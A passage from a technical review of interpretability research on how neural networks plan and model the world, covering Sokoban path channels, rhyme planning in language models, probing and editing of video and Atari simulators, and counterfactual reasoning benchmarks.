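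The network's training is "model-free", meaning that it isn't trained to predict the next state. It gains points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 points per step. It can still learn to predict states if that helps it score. Its behaviour already suggested planning, since it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, found that on harder levels it walks back and forth to gain time. But extra time could also help a network that works through a long list of rules of thumb instead of planning.

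In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network's activations encode a plan. They gave each square two labels: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either label could be "never". Linear probes on a square's activations alone predicted its labels far better than probes on the raw board. Over the whole board, the predicted labels usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

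The team also watched these routes develop. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In some levels the network first formed an obvious route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the team held the player still for five steps, the decoded plan predicted the player's later moves more accurately. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network carries out something like a two-way search, though their evidence for this was mainly examples.

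They had stronger evidence that the plans affect behaviour. In 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, they edited the network's activations, adding the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short path and its vector for a direction of movement at the start of the long path. The player then took the long path in 90–99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited. A similar edit made the player push a box along a longer route in 56–81% of attempts. Random vectors succeeded in at most 34% of attempts.

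### How the plan grows from both ends

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan, and the team call these path channels. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that the player will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes in different directions from the same square.

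Erasing what the path channels carried over from one step to the next reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

A corridor of six squares shows how the plan grows. The box is on square 1 and the target is on square 6, so the player has to push right from squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. First, kernels that read the board mark square 1, where the box is, and square 5, just before the target. Then, in this simplified version, one plan extension kernel copies each mark one square to the right and another copies each mark one square to the left.

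| "Box right" channel | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | → | | | | → | |
| After one update | → | → | | → | → | |
| After two updates | → | → | → | → | → | |

The two halves meet after two updates, whereas a plan that grew only from the box would need four. Negative signals at the target and next to the box stop the plan from running past either end. Other kernels copy marks from one direction's channel to another's, which allows the route to turn. These kernels have smaller weights, so the plan usually continues straight when it can.

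If square 4 is a wall, the number there becomes negative. The kernel that copies marks to the left now copies the negative number to square 3, then to square 2, and so on. This erases the failed route, starting from its far end, until another route can replace it. The network can therefore backtrack without a separate procedure.

When two routes are open, the channels for different directions inhibit each other. Suppose the numbers on the box's square are 0.6 for "down" and 0.5 for "right", and each update subtracts half of the other direction's number. After one update they are 0.35 and 0.2, and after two they are 0.25 and 0.025, so "down" is now ten times as large as "right". In the real network each direction also reinforces itself, which keeps the stronger one from fading.

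Taufeeque and colleagues tested these mechanisms by changing them:

- In one level, a route that had grown backward from the target hit a wall, withdrew and took another branch. When the team made the numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it.
- They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels. Removing the negative number kept the neighbouring part of the plan alive in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.
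- Cutting the connections between "down" and "right" left two competing routes active at once.

They could also repair a failure on boards much larger than the ten-by-ten ones used in training, where the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40 level. This also required a substitute output layer, because the original accepts only one board size. Larger factors could make the plan get stuck or change chaotically.

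### An algorithm and a world model in the same weights

The extension kernels are steps in an algorithm, but they also encode how the world changes. One kernel in effect maps a box pushed right from square 3 forward to square 4. The other maps a box that was pushed right onto square 4 back to square 3, the only square it could have come from. The backward answer was also unique for the cart on the open track. Together with the signals that block routes through walls, the kernels form part of a transition model, even though training never required the network to predict a state.

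The model is only partial. It represents routes for boxes and for the player, but the team did not find a sequence of complete future boards like the grids that Wichers and colleagues decoded. The network also has a crude way of judging plans. When the team started it with two unfinished routes, each two squares short of completion, it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. It normally chooses short routes only because they connect first. The training reward penalises every step, so the way the network judges plans differs slightly from the reward it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe it as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own search.

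Even so, this is much closer to a general search procedure than what researchers have found in Leela. The same few operations extend, reject and select routes wherever the boxes and walls are, and they work on boards of new sizes. Four other networks with different random starting weights developed the same main structures. The network's design probably makes this procedure easier to learn, because each update carries information one square and boxes also move one square at a time. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another type of network that plays Sokoban, but nobody has described its algorithm in similar detail. The account of the DRC still leaves 21 channels unexplained and doesn't cover how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

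### Planning a rhyme

Attribution graphs by Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes before it writes a line of verse. They had expected the model, which writes one word at a time, to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line.

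When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit". They could also insert a word that the model had not been considering. In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green", and the new line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, they tried such changes at different positions, and only those at the line break worked. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", and suppressing them led to a different transition that suited "habit".

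In this sense the model works backward from a goal, since it selects an end word first and then chooses earlier words that lead to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls these two stages forward and backward planning. If e is the planned end word, the probability of writing w next is

P(w | text, e) = P(w | text) × P(e | text, w) / P(e | text).

The second factor on the right is the probability of reaching e if the model writes w now. A network could estimate it by searching through ways to continue the line after each possible w. It could also learn a direct association, for example that "like a" is a good way to lead up to an animal. The published experiments fit this second explanation, since they show a link from the end word to an earlier word but no chain of intermediate steps like the one between a target and a box in Sokoban. Haiku also had two candidate words active, but there is no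 evidence that it drafted a line for each and compared the lines.

It isn't clear how common even this kind of planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, possibly because their method missed some. Results from other models depend on the test. *What's the plan?* reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, whose rhymes could be changed by steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations). *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, which requires the same representation to cause both the planned word and earlier words that prepare for it. For instance, a plan to write "accountant" should also cause the model to write "an" before it instead of "a". Some models met the standard in this simple case, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead when they wrote couplets.

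*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a linear probe could read the upcoming rhyme at the line break, and worked better in larger models. But replacing the activations there showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. The other models continued to rely on the earlier word they had to rhyme with.

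## What happens inside visual world models when they predict the future?

Unlike the Sokoban network, some networks are trained specifically to predict future states. Given an image of a situation and an action, such a network predicts what the camera will show next. Engineers call the whole network a "world model", whether or not it contains one in the sense used so far.

### How a learned simulator works

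A typical simulator has three parts. An encoder compresses the images seen so far into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. A transition step takes this state and an action a and computes the next latent state. A decoder turns the result back into an image:

z_t = encoder(images up to time t), ẑ_{t+1} = transition(z_t, a_t), next image = decoder(ẑ_{t+1}).

In a rollout, the transition step runs on its own predictions instead of new images. *False Prophets* (2026) explains that an agent can therefore query the simulator repeatedly without carrying out any of the actions. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) traces the design to a 2018 system by Ha and Schmidhuber, in which a small controller learned to act inside the simulated environment. The Dreamer agents also learn this way.

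Small errors can grow during a rollout. Suppose the encoder estimates the velocity of the cart on a track as 1.1 when it is 1. If nobody pushes the cart, the predicted position is off by 0.1 after one step and by 3 after 30. The encoder can't get the velocity from a single image, so it needs several images or a memory of earlier ones.

### Moving a car along a curve

In the mountain-car environment, a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* trained a small simulator to predict the next image after a random push to the left or right. It then plotted the encoder's activations for images of the car at different positions. The points formed a curve, where neighbouring points represented neighbouring positions.

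The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the string and moved the activations along it. In the predicted images, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activations in a straight line from one position to another, some of the images were garbled, and in others the car teleported to a different part of the hill.

For example, suppose the activations lie on a half-circle, with the left side of the valley at (−1, 0), the bottom at (0, 1) and the right side at (1, 0). Following the curve from left to right moves the car through the bottom, but the midpoint of the straight line is (0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any position. If the curve winds back and forth, the line may also cross another part of it, and the car then appears at the position that part represents. Adding a fixed direction to the activations, which worked for the discs in Othello, can therefore fail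 for a quantity that varies continuously.

The experiment shows that the simulator's output depends on the position stored along the curve. But Goodfire presents it as an illustration and gives no success rates. The experiment also doesn't show how the transition step moves the car by combining its position, its momentum and the push.

### Reading the state of two Atari simulators

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) looked for the state of the game inside IRIS and DIAMOND, two simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains.

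The table shows how well linear probes could read four quantities in Breakout. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, best layer | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

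The paddle and the score don't count as learned under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because an equally simple probe can read them from the pixels. The ball's position does count, although probes read its vertical coordinate only moderately well. In IRIS, a probe can already read the horizontal position from the encoder with an R² of 0.83, so the transformer adds very little. Zhang suggests that the encoder handles where things are and the transformer handles how they change, but probes on single images can't test this. In Pong, which has fewer objects, probes on both simulators reached an R² of 0.97 or more for the ball.

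To test whether IRIS uses these quantities, Zhang shifted its activations along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of about 0.97, and shifts along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of shifts along the ball's. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because almost any disturbance has a larger effect when it is larger, and Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball moved to the intended place. The Othello and mountain-car experiments were a better test because they checked whether the output matched a chosen state.

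### High scores with poor rollouts

A simulator might represent the present correctly and still predict the future badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a simulator faithful if it meets two conditions. Different real states must have different latent states, and the transition step must agree with reality:

transition(encoding of the present, action) = encoding of the real next state.

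Like the condition for causal abstraction, this requires two routes to give the same result. Latent rollout consistency measures their agreement over longer periods. It is the R², expressed as a percentage, between the final latent state of a rollout and the latent state the encoder computes from the real images.

When given the exact state, a simulator-based agent called TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 878 on a task where it had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart. When given one image and the correct velocities instead, it still earned 865, but its consistency after 30 steps was only 5%. TD-MPC2 also has components that learn from rewards which situations are valuable and which actions to take. When the researchers removed these components and planned with the transition step alone, agents with inaccurate rollouts did much worse, so the reward-trained components had evidently been compensating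 for the simulator's errors.

LeWorldModel, which learns only to predict and leaves planning to a separate search, showed the opposite pattern. Its consistency was 94.4% under the same conditions, but it earned a reward of only 195. Swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps, so accurate short rollouts weren't enough.

Velocity was a large part of the problem. Giving TD-MPC2 the correct velocities in addition to its usual three images raised its consistency after ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8%, but doing the same for DreamerV3 did not help. The researchers also replaced the images with scrambled versions of the exact state, which contained the same information in a more complicated form. LeWorldModel failed the task once the scrambling had two layers. These environments are much simpler than most that engineers want to simulate, so difficult physics is unlikely to explain the failures.

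### Does an internal correction last?

Most interpretability experiments judge an edit by the model's next output. During a rollout, later predictions may preserve the edit's effect or erase it. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three simulators. DIAMOND predicts each image from the previous four, DreamerV3 carries a recurrent memory from step to step, and STORM uses a transformer with a stored history of latent states. The tasks were Crafter (a survival game), Cartpole (a pole on a cart) and CoinRun (a platform game).

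Each test starts with real images, after which the simulator makes four predictions on its own. The researchers edit its activations once, while it makes the next prediction, and then let it make eight more without interference. A second run has no edit but uses the same actions and the same random noise, so any difference between the runs comes from the edit. If q(h) is the quality of the prediction h steps after the edit, on a scale from 0 to 100, the two measures are

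immediate gain = q_edited(0) − q_untouched(0),

sustained gain = average of q_edited(h) − q_untouched(h) for h = 1 to 8.

Quality is defined differently for each task. In CoinRun, it is how much of the terrain is correct. The test set contained 229 situations from 133 episodes or levels, and the researchers ran each with three random seeds.

The first edit was a reference edit, an interchange intervention that replaces the simulator's activations with those computed from real images. In one CoinRun example, it raised STORM's terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so the edit's advantage had shrunk from 24.2 percentage points to 8.7.

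The reference edit shows whether a correction is possible at the chosen location, but not whether anyone knows how to produce it. The team therefore tested ten editing methods based on probes, average differences between activations, and small trained networks. These methods are given what the image should show and must compute how to change the activations. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

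| Simulator and task | Reference edit, immediate | Reference edit, sustained | Best of ten methods, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
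| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The reference edit had a lasting benefit in all nine cases, although the benefit declined over the rollout in five of them. The other methods mostly failed. Even the last column overstates their success, because it shows the best of ten, selected after the test, and many of the individual gains could be due to chance.

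The main failure was that the methods did not generalize to new situations. Of the 90 combinations of method, simulator and task, 68 did worse on the test than on the data used to tune them, and 25 helped on the tuning data but did harm on the test. One method's edits to DreamerV3 were large enough but in the wrong direction, while another's edits to DIAMOND were mostly too small. The methods had only 15 to 36 training situations per task, so more data might help considerably.

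Yao and colleagues also traced how the effect of an edit persists. One step after the edit, they reset one part of the simulator to its value in the unedited run and checked whether the effect survived. In DIAMOND, the effect persisted mainly through the newest image. In DreamerV3, it persisted through the recurrent memory, even though they had edited a different part of the state. In STORM, it persisted through both the current latent state and the stored history.

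The editing methods learn to fix the present image, so the team retrained one to improve the next four predictions instead. This raised its sustained gain in only five of the nine cases. On DIAMOND, the gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points in Cartpole but fell from 0.39 to −1.17 in CoinRun.

### Do actions have the right effect?

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, changed the action instead of the activations. Her test carries out the same actions in the real environment and in the simulator, then compares their effects. It has three stages:

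1. A linear probe must be able to read the relevant quantity from the encoding of real images.
2. The probe must also detect the actions' real effects from images recorded afterwards.
3. If both conditions hold, the test compares the effects in the simulator's rollout with the real ones.

The first two stages keep us from blaming the transition step for information that the encoder never captured or the probe can't read. Vakalis applied the test to the speed of a simulated running robot after five steps, and to the spin speed of an object turned by a finger. The table shows R² at each stage. At the last stage, a negative value means that the simulator did worse than predicting that the actions would have no effect.

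| Simulator and task | Present state | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, running (3 versions) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| PreJEPA, running (5 versions) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| LeWorldModel, spinning (3 versions) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

In the running task, LeWorldModel's latent state as a whole changed in nearly the right direction. But the part that the probe reads as speed changed in directions almost unrelated to the right ones, and the changes were 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Comparing only the latent states as a whole would have missed this. PreJEPA, a simulator built on a separately trained image network, predicted almost no effect.

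On a simpler test in the same environment, where Vakalis compared predicted outcomes instead of effects, LeWorldModel's error had been less than half that of TD-MPC2. A simulator can predict outcomes accurately and still get the effects of actions wrong. Suppose two actions lead to speeds of 5.0 and 5.2, and a simulator predicts 5.1 and 5.0. Each prediction is within 4% of the truth, but the simulator ranks the actions in the wrong order, which matters more for planning.

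The extreme scores in the running task deserve some caution, because the probe detected the actions' effects poorly even from real images. The spinning task is a better test in this respect, and two of the three versions tested there got the effects partly right. For all 11 versions, the probe still did reliably worse on the predicted outcome than on the real one.

The Intervention Gap and RolloutFaith test different abilities. A simulator could carry corrected terrain forward through a rollout but mispredict what happens when the player jumps. An engineer would want evidence of both abilities before trusting a simulator for planning.

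### Do video models learn physical laws?

Video generators produce much more realistic images than these simulators, but many of them take a text prompt instead of actions. According to *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), this makes it hard to tell whether an apple in the video falls because the model has captured the physics or because the prompt described the fall.

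*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training diffusion models on simulated videos of moving and colliding balls, without text. The models were given three frames and generated the rest. For a ball moving at constant speed, the best model's velocity error was 0.012 on new videos within the range of its training data, close to the measurement error of 0.010. The error was 0.427 for speeds and sizes outside that range, and neither more data nor larger models fixed this. More data did help with new combinations of familiar objects, reducing the share of implausible videos from 67% to 10%.

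The models seemed to imitate the most similar training example. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction for no reason. If all the red objects in training had been balls, a red square could turn into a ball. These models had at most a few hundred million parameters. Kang and colleagues could judge them only by their output, but more recent studies look inside visual world models.

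Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learn by filling in hidden parts of videos. They trained probes to tell ordinary videos from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or change shape. About a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy jumped from chance to 85–95%. Probes could read an object's speed from the early layers, but could read its direction of motion only from the depth where that jump occurred. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 12-layer VideoMAE model, with a peak at layer 5.

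Joseph and colleagues found that information about direction was spread across many dimensions of the network's activity. A conventional physics engine would instead store direction in one or two variables and use them for every calculation. Neurons that respond to particular directions form a ring, but editing the ring alone did not change the direction that a probe read. Editing a single probe direction left an error of more than 80°, while coordinated edits to dozens of them reduced it to less than 0.5°. The information about direction also hardly overlapped with the information that distinguished possible from impossible videos.

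The two abilities share some computation. Stopping certain attention heads from comparing nearby parts of the video reduced R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible videos from 78.3% to 61.7%. Recognition of still images hardly changed.

These results count against a compact physics engine in the encoders, but they don't rule one out elsewhere. The team did not study V-JEPA 2's separate predictor, and they measured the success of their edits with probes rather than predicted videos.

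Physical information is also present inside video generators. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) found that linear probes could read speed, direction, momentum and gravity from the activations of three generators, including Wan 2.1. The probes could read direction even when the input was still too noisy to reveal it. They could not read gravity from the input even without noise, so the network must have computed it or at least made it much easier to read. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that generators' activations often distinguished plausible videos from implausible ones at least as well as the activations of networks designed to represent videos.

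A generator can contain this information without using it, and so still produce impossible videos. The information may still be useful. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) looks for such signals early in generation, when dropping an implausible video saves the computing power needed to finish it.

Together, these studies give good evidence that video models represent physical quantities, but much less evidence that the models apply general laws to those quantities. A stronger test would be to change a generator's internal representation of a quantity such as gravity and check whether objects fall at the right rate, including at values outside the training data.

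### Why language-model tools fit these systems badly

Standard interpretability software was designed for transformers that read sequences of tokens. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, point out that it does not support actions, time steps in an environment, or rollouts. Researchers therefore rewrite their probes and interventions for each new simulator, which makes results hard to compare.

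A model's state can be hard to read. DreamerV3 computes a probability distribution over latent states and then draws a sample from it. In Vakalis's experiments, a probe could reliably read the robot's current speed from the distribution but not from the sample or the recurrent memory. Diffusion models also complicate probing because they process each image or video many times, so *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) probed a generator at several stages of noise removal.

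Predicted images are also harder to score than words. Yao and colleagues planned to include Breakout, but their detector found the ball in 86.4% of DIAMOND's predicted images, 5.1% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's. They couldn't measure whether an edit had moved a ball that the detector couldn't find, so they replaced the game with CoinRun.

WorldModelLens, a software library by Challagundla and colleagues, gives different simulators a common interface. Each simulator must provide an encoder, a transition step, a starting state and a way to draw samples, while decoders and reward predictors are optional. A researcher can then record activations at any time step, or replay a rollout with one activation changed and see how the predicted future differs. The library is at an early stage, and its only detailed demonstration uses I-JEPA, a network that predicts hidden parts of still images and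 takes no actions, so the demonstration does not show that the library works for rollouts.

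## Can multimodal models reason from an outcome back to its cause?

Explaining an outcome, unlike predicting one, means working out which action or earlier situation produced it. A multimodal system, which handles more than one kind of data, may receive the outcome as a picture and the possible causes as text. Connecting them should be easier if information from text, images and actions is combined in one internal model of the situation, but a network could also have a separate model for each.

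### Do text and images share a representation?

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". But these neurons were in CLIP's image network, so the finding did not show that images share a representation with ordinary text input.

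In many current vision-language models, an image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, which a language model processes alongside the vectors for words. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) tests how early in the language model the two kinds of vector match. Its method takes the representation of a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer and constructs an image with a similar representation. Even at layer 1, the images looked like what the word refers to.

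*Through the LENS* (2026) sorts the activations of LLaVA, a vision-language model, into clusters and pushes activations towards the centre of one cluster. At layer 8, pushing image tokens towards a cluster of mostly text worked about as well as pushing them towards a cluster of mostly images, even though no cluster at that layer was a real mixture of the two. There were 55 mixed clusters at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. Text and images can therefore have interchangeable effects while occupying different regions of the activation space.

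Studies based on sparse autoencoders disagree about how much is shared between images and text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that similar features were active when LLaVA defined a clock and when it described a picture of one. But in both cases the model was writing about clocks, which could explain the overlap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that extracted concepts tend to be active for images alone or text alone. It proposes counting a concept as shared only if its average squared activation is the same for both.

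Spatial layout seems to match less well than objects do. A text-only model can represent it, since *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, from about the third layer of a small Llama model, linear probes could distinguish "above", "below", "left" and "right". But *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) gave CLIP images with two captions each, one with the spatial relation reversed, and the image's vector was closer to the correct caption only 34% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

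A model may also represent a layout correctly and still answer wrongly. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026), models chose the right relation from two options but switched to a wrong one when it was added as a third option. Probes still recovered the true relation in these cases with over 98.5% accuracy.

The most direct evidence that the two kinds of data share some spatial computation comes from *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026). It defines a direction that separates text from images,

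v = (average text vector − average image vector) / length of that difference,

and finds that this direction affects how models solve spatial problems posed entirely in text. The study concludes that the models need the direction for these problems, which doesn't mean that they build a picture-like scene. All of these experiments concern objects and layouts, so they leave open whether actions belong to the same representation.

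### When does it help to draw the situation?

If a model's words represent space poorly, it might reason better by drawing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, tested this with BAGEL, an open model that generates both text and images. They distinguish two abilities. World reconstruction means working out a whole scene from a few views of it, so that the model can produce a view it has not seen. World simulation is their name for forward prediction. In symbols, with o for an observation, the two are

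P(new view | views 1 to n) and P(o_{t+1} | observations and actions up to time t).

The team trained versions of BAGEL to reason in up to three ways: without stating the situation at each step, by describing it in text (for example, as coordinates), or by drawing it. The table shows where drawing helped.

| Task | Ability | Did drawing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the holes in a folded, punched and unfolded sheet | simulation | yes |
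| Track objects through a series of changes | simulation | yes |
| Follow a bouncing ball | simulation | yes |
| Work out an unseen side of a stack of cubes | reconstruction | yes |
| Locate cameras, objects and regions in real scenes | reconstruction | for some questions |
| Find a way through a maze | simulation | no |
| Play Sokoban | simulation | no |

In the paper-folding task, every fold has an opposite, so a model can work backward by simulating the unfolding. Suppose someone takes a sheet with four columns, folds the right half over the left, and punches a hole in column 1. Unfolding the sheet reveals a second hole in column 4. BAGEL learned to do this with less than a quarter as many training examples when it used drawings instead of text. In the cube task, more than half of the views it drew had the right shape, while the views it described in text were almost always wrong.

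Wu and colleagues also prove that an explicit description of the situation can't reduce uncertainty about the next reasoning step by more than the information it carries about the situation, or by more than the information the step requires. A step in a maze requires only the current position, which the model can track without drawing.

To check this, Wu and colleagues hid all coordinates from BAGEL's written reasoning and trained nonlinear probes to recover them from its activations. The probes did no better than chance on a network with random weights, did better on the pretrained model, and were almost perfect after the model was trained on mazes. As with Othello-GPT, only an intervention could show that BAGEL uses these positions to choose its route.

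### Asking for the result, the action or the starting point

The drawing experiments mostly follow events forward. *WOVEN*, published in October 2026, asks about the same events in several directions. Its team used a video generator to produce short clips from a starting image and a description of an action, so that the initial state s, the action a and the final state s′ were all known. They turned the clips into 36,076 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. If a clip shows someone moving a cup from the left of a table to the right, the questions could be:

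- **Forward:** given the cup on the left and the action, which image shows the result?
- **Inverse:** given both images, what was the action?
- **Removal:** given the action and the cup on the right, what would the scene look like if the action had not happened?
- **Substitution:** given the same information as in removal, what would a different action have led to from the same starting point?

The correct answer to a removal question is always the initial state, so the question amounts to a backward query, P(s | s′, a). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for the strongest models from four developers. Guessing would give 25%.

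| | Forward | Inverse | Removal | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 | 81.7 | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 77.6 | 77.5 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.7 | 74.7 | 54.8 | 72.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.3 | 76.6 | 63.6 | 64.5 |

These models were about equally good at predicting results and identifying actions, but worse at recovering the starting point. The last two columns cover fewer kinds of action than the first two, so the fairest comparison is between removal and substitution. Of the 24 models that did better than chance, 23 scored lower on removal than on substitution, and the average gap was 11 percentage points. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model, got a removal question wrong, it chose the result of the actual action 63.6% of the time, so it often failed to undo the action. OpenAI has since released stronger models than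 GPT-5.4, and the gap may be smaller for those.

Many weaker models scored much higher on inverse questions than on forward ones (69.4% versus 24.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, for example). The question format may explain part of this difference, because an inverse question can offer short descriptions of actions, while a forward question requires the model to compare several images.

### Counterfactuals in three steps

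Removal and substitution are counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Answering them can require more than ordinary prediction, because the outcome contains evidence about causes that nobody observed. Yu and Inamura (2026), in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, write the next state as

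s′ = f(s, a, u),

where u stands for the hidden causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided counterfactual reasoning into three steps:

1. **Abduction:** use what happened to infer the hidden causes, P(u | s, a, s′).
2. **Action:** replace the actual action a with a different one, b, and leave the hidden causes as they were.
3. **Prediction:** run the model forward to get f(s, b, u).

If several values of u fit the evidence, the probability of an alternative outcome s″ is

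P(s″ under b | s, a, s′) = Σ_u P(u | s, a, s′) × P(s″ | s, b, u).

We can illustrate this with the cart on a track by adding an unseen wind u, so that v′ = v + a + u and x′ = x + v′. The cart starts at position 2 with velocity 1 and receives a push of +1. Without wind it would reach position 4 with velocity 2, but it ends up at position 2 with velocity 0. What would have happened without the push?

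Abduction gives u = v′ − v − a = 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, a strong headwind. The action step changes the push to 0. Prediction then gives v′ = 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and x′ = 2 − 1 = 1, so the wind would have blown the cart back to (1, −1). Someone who skipped abduction and assumed calm weather would have answered (3, 1).

Replacing the action also means ignoring why it happened. If drivers push harder into a headwind, hard pushes will be correlated with slow carts in the data, even though pushing speeds a cart up. Yu and Inamura therefore distinguish P(s′ | s, a), what usually follows an action, from P(s′ | s, do(a)), what follows when someone imposes it.

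The example also shows a limitation of the removal questions. Without the push, the cart would have been at (1, −1), not in its initial state of (2, 1). The initial state is the right answer only if the scene would have stayed still without the action. That assumption is reasonable for a cup on a table, but not for a cup that is already falling.

Substitution can even be easier than recovering the initial state. Suppose we know only that a push of +1 led to (2, 0). The initial position was 2 − 0 = 2, but the initial velocity could have been 1 with a wind of −2, or 0 with a wind of −1. In either case, a push of 0 would have led to (1, −1). A model could therefore answer some substitution questions without knowing the full initial state, which may be one reason removal is harder for models.

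Engineers can also build some of these steps into a model. *InfluenceField* (Yang, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a row of falling dominoes. To work out what would have happened without the middle one, the system changes the representation at that domino's location and runs the scene forward again, using the same transition step as for the real scene. The system scored 13.1 percentage points higher than its base model on a test of causal questions about videos. However, the shared step runs forward both times, so this result doesn't show that the same mechanism can also run backward.

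### Does practice in one direction help with the others?

Training on 22,728 of the questions in *WOVEN* raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 26.4% to 89.3%. The model also scored 88.2% in two kinds of place it had not seen in training. But it scored only 38.3% on questions that changed the layout or appearance of the initial scene and kept the action and answer options the same, compared with about 98% for people. The model may have learned an action's typical effect better than its effect in a particular scene.

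The training also raised scores on 12 of 26 outside benchmarks by more than two percentage points. Smaller training sets of about 2,000 questions improved scores on 22 of them, if we count the best of 11 sets for each benchmark. Scores did not improve on any of the four benchmarks on still scenes and general video questions, so the benefit seems specific to reasoning about change.

The team trained the model on a single type of question to see whether learning to reason in one direction helps it reason in another. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

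| Trained only on | Forward | Inverse | Removal | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, inspecting objects | +65 | +19 | +25 | +48 |
| Substitution, inspecting objects | +60 | +48 | −1 | +66 |
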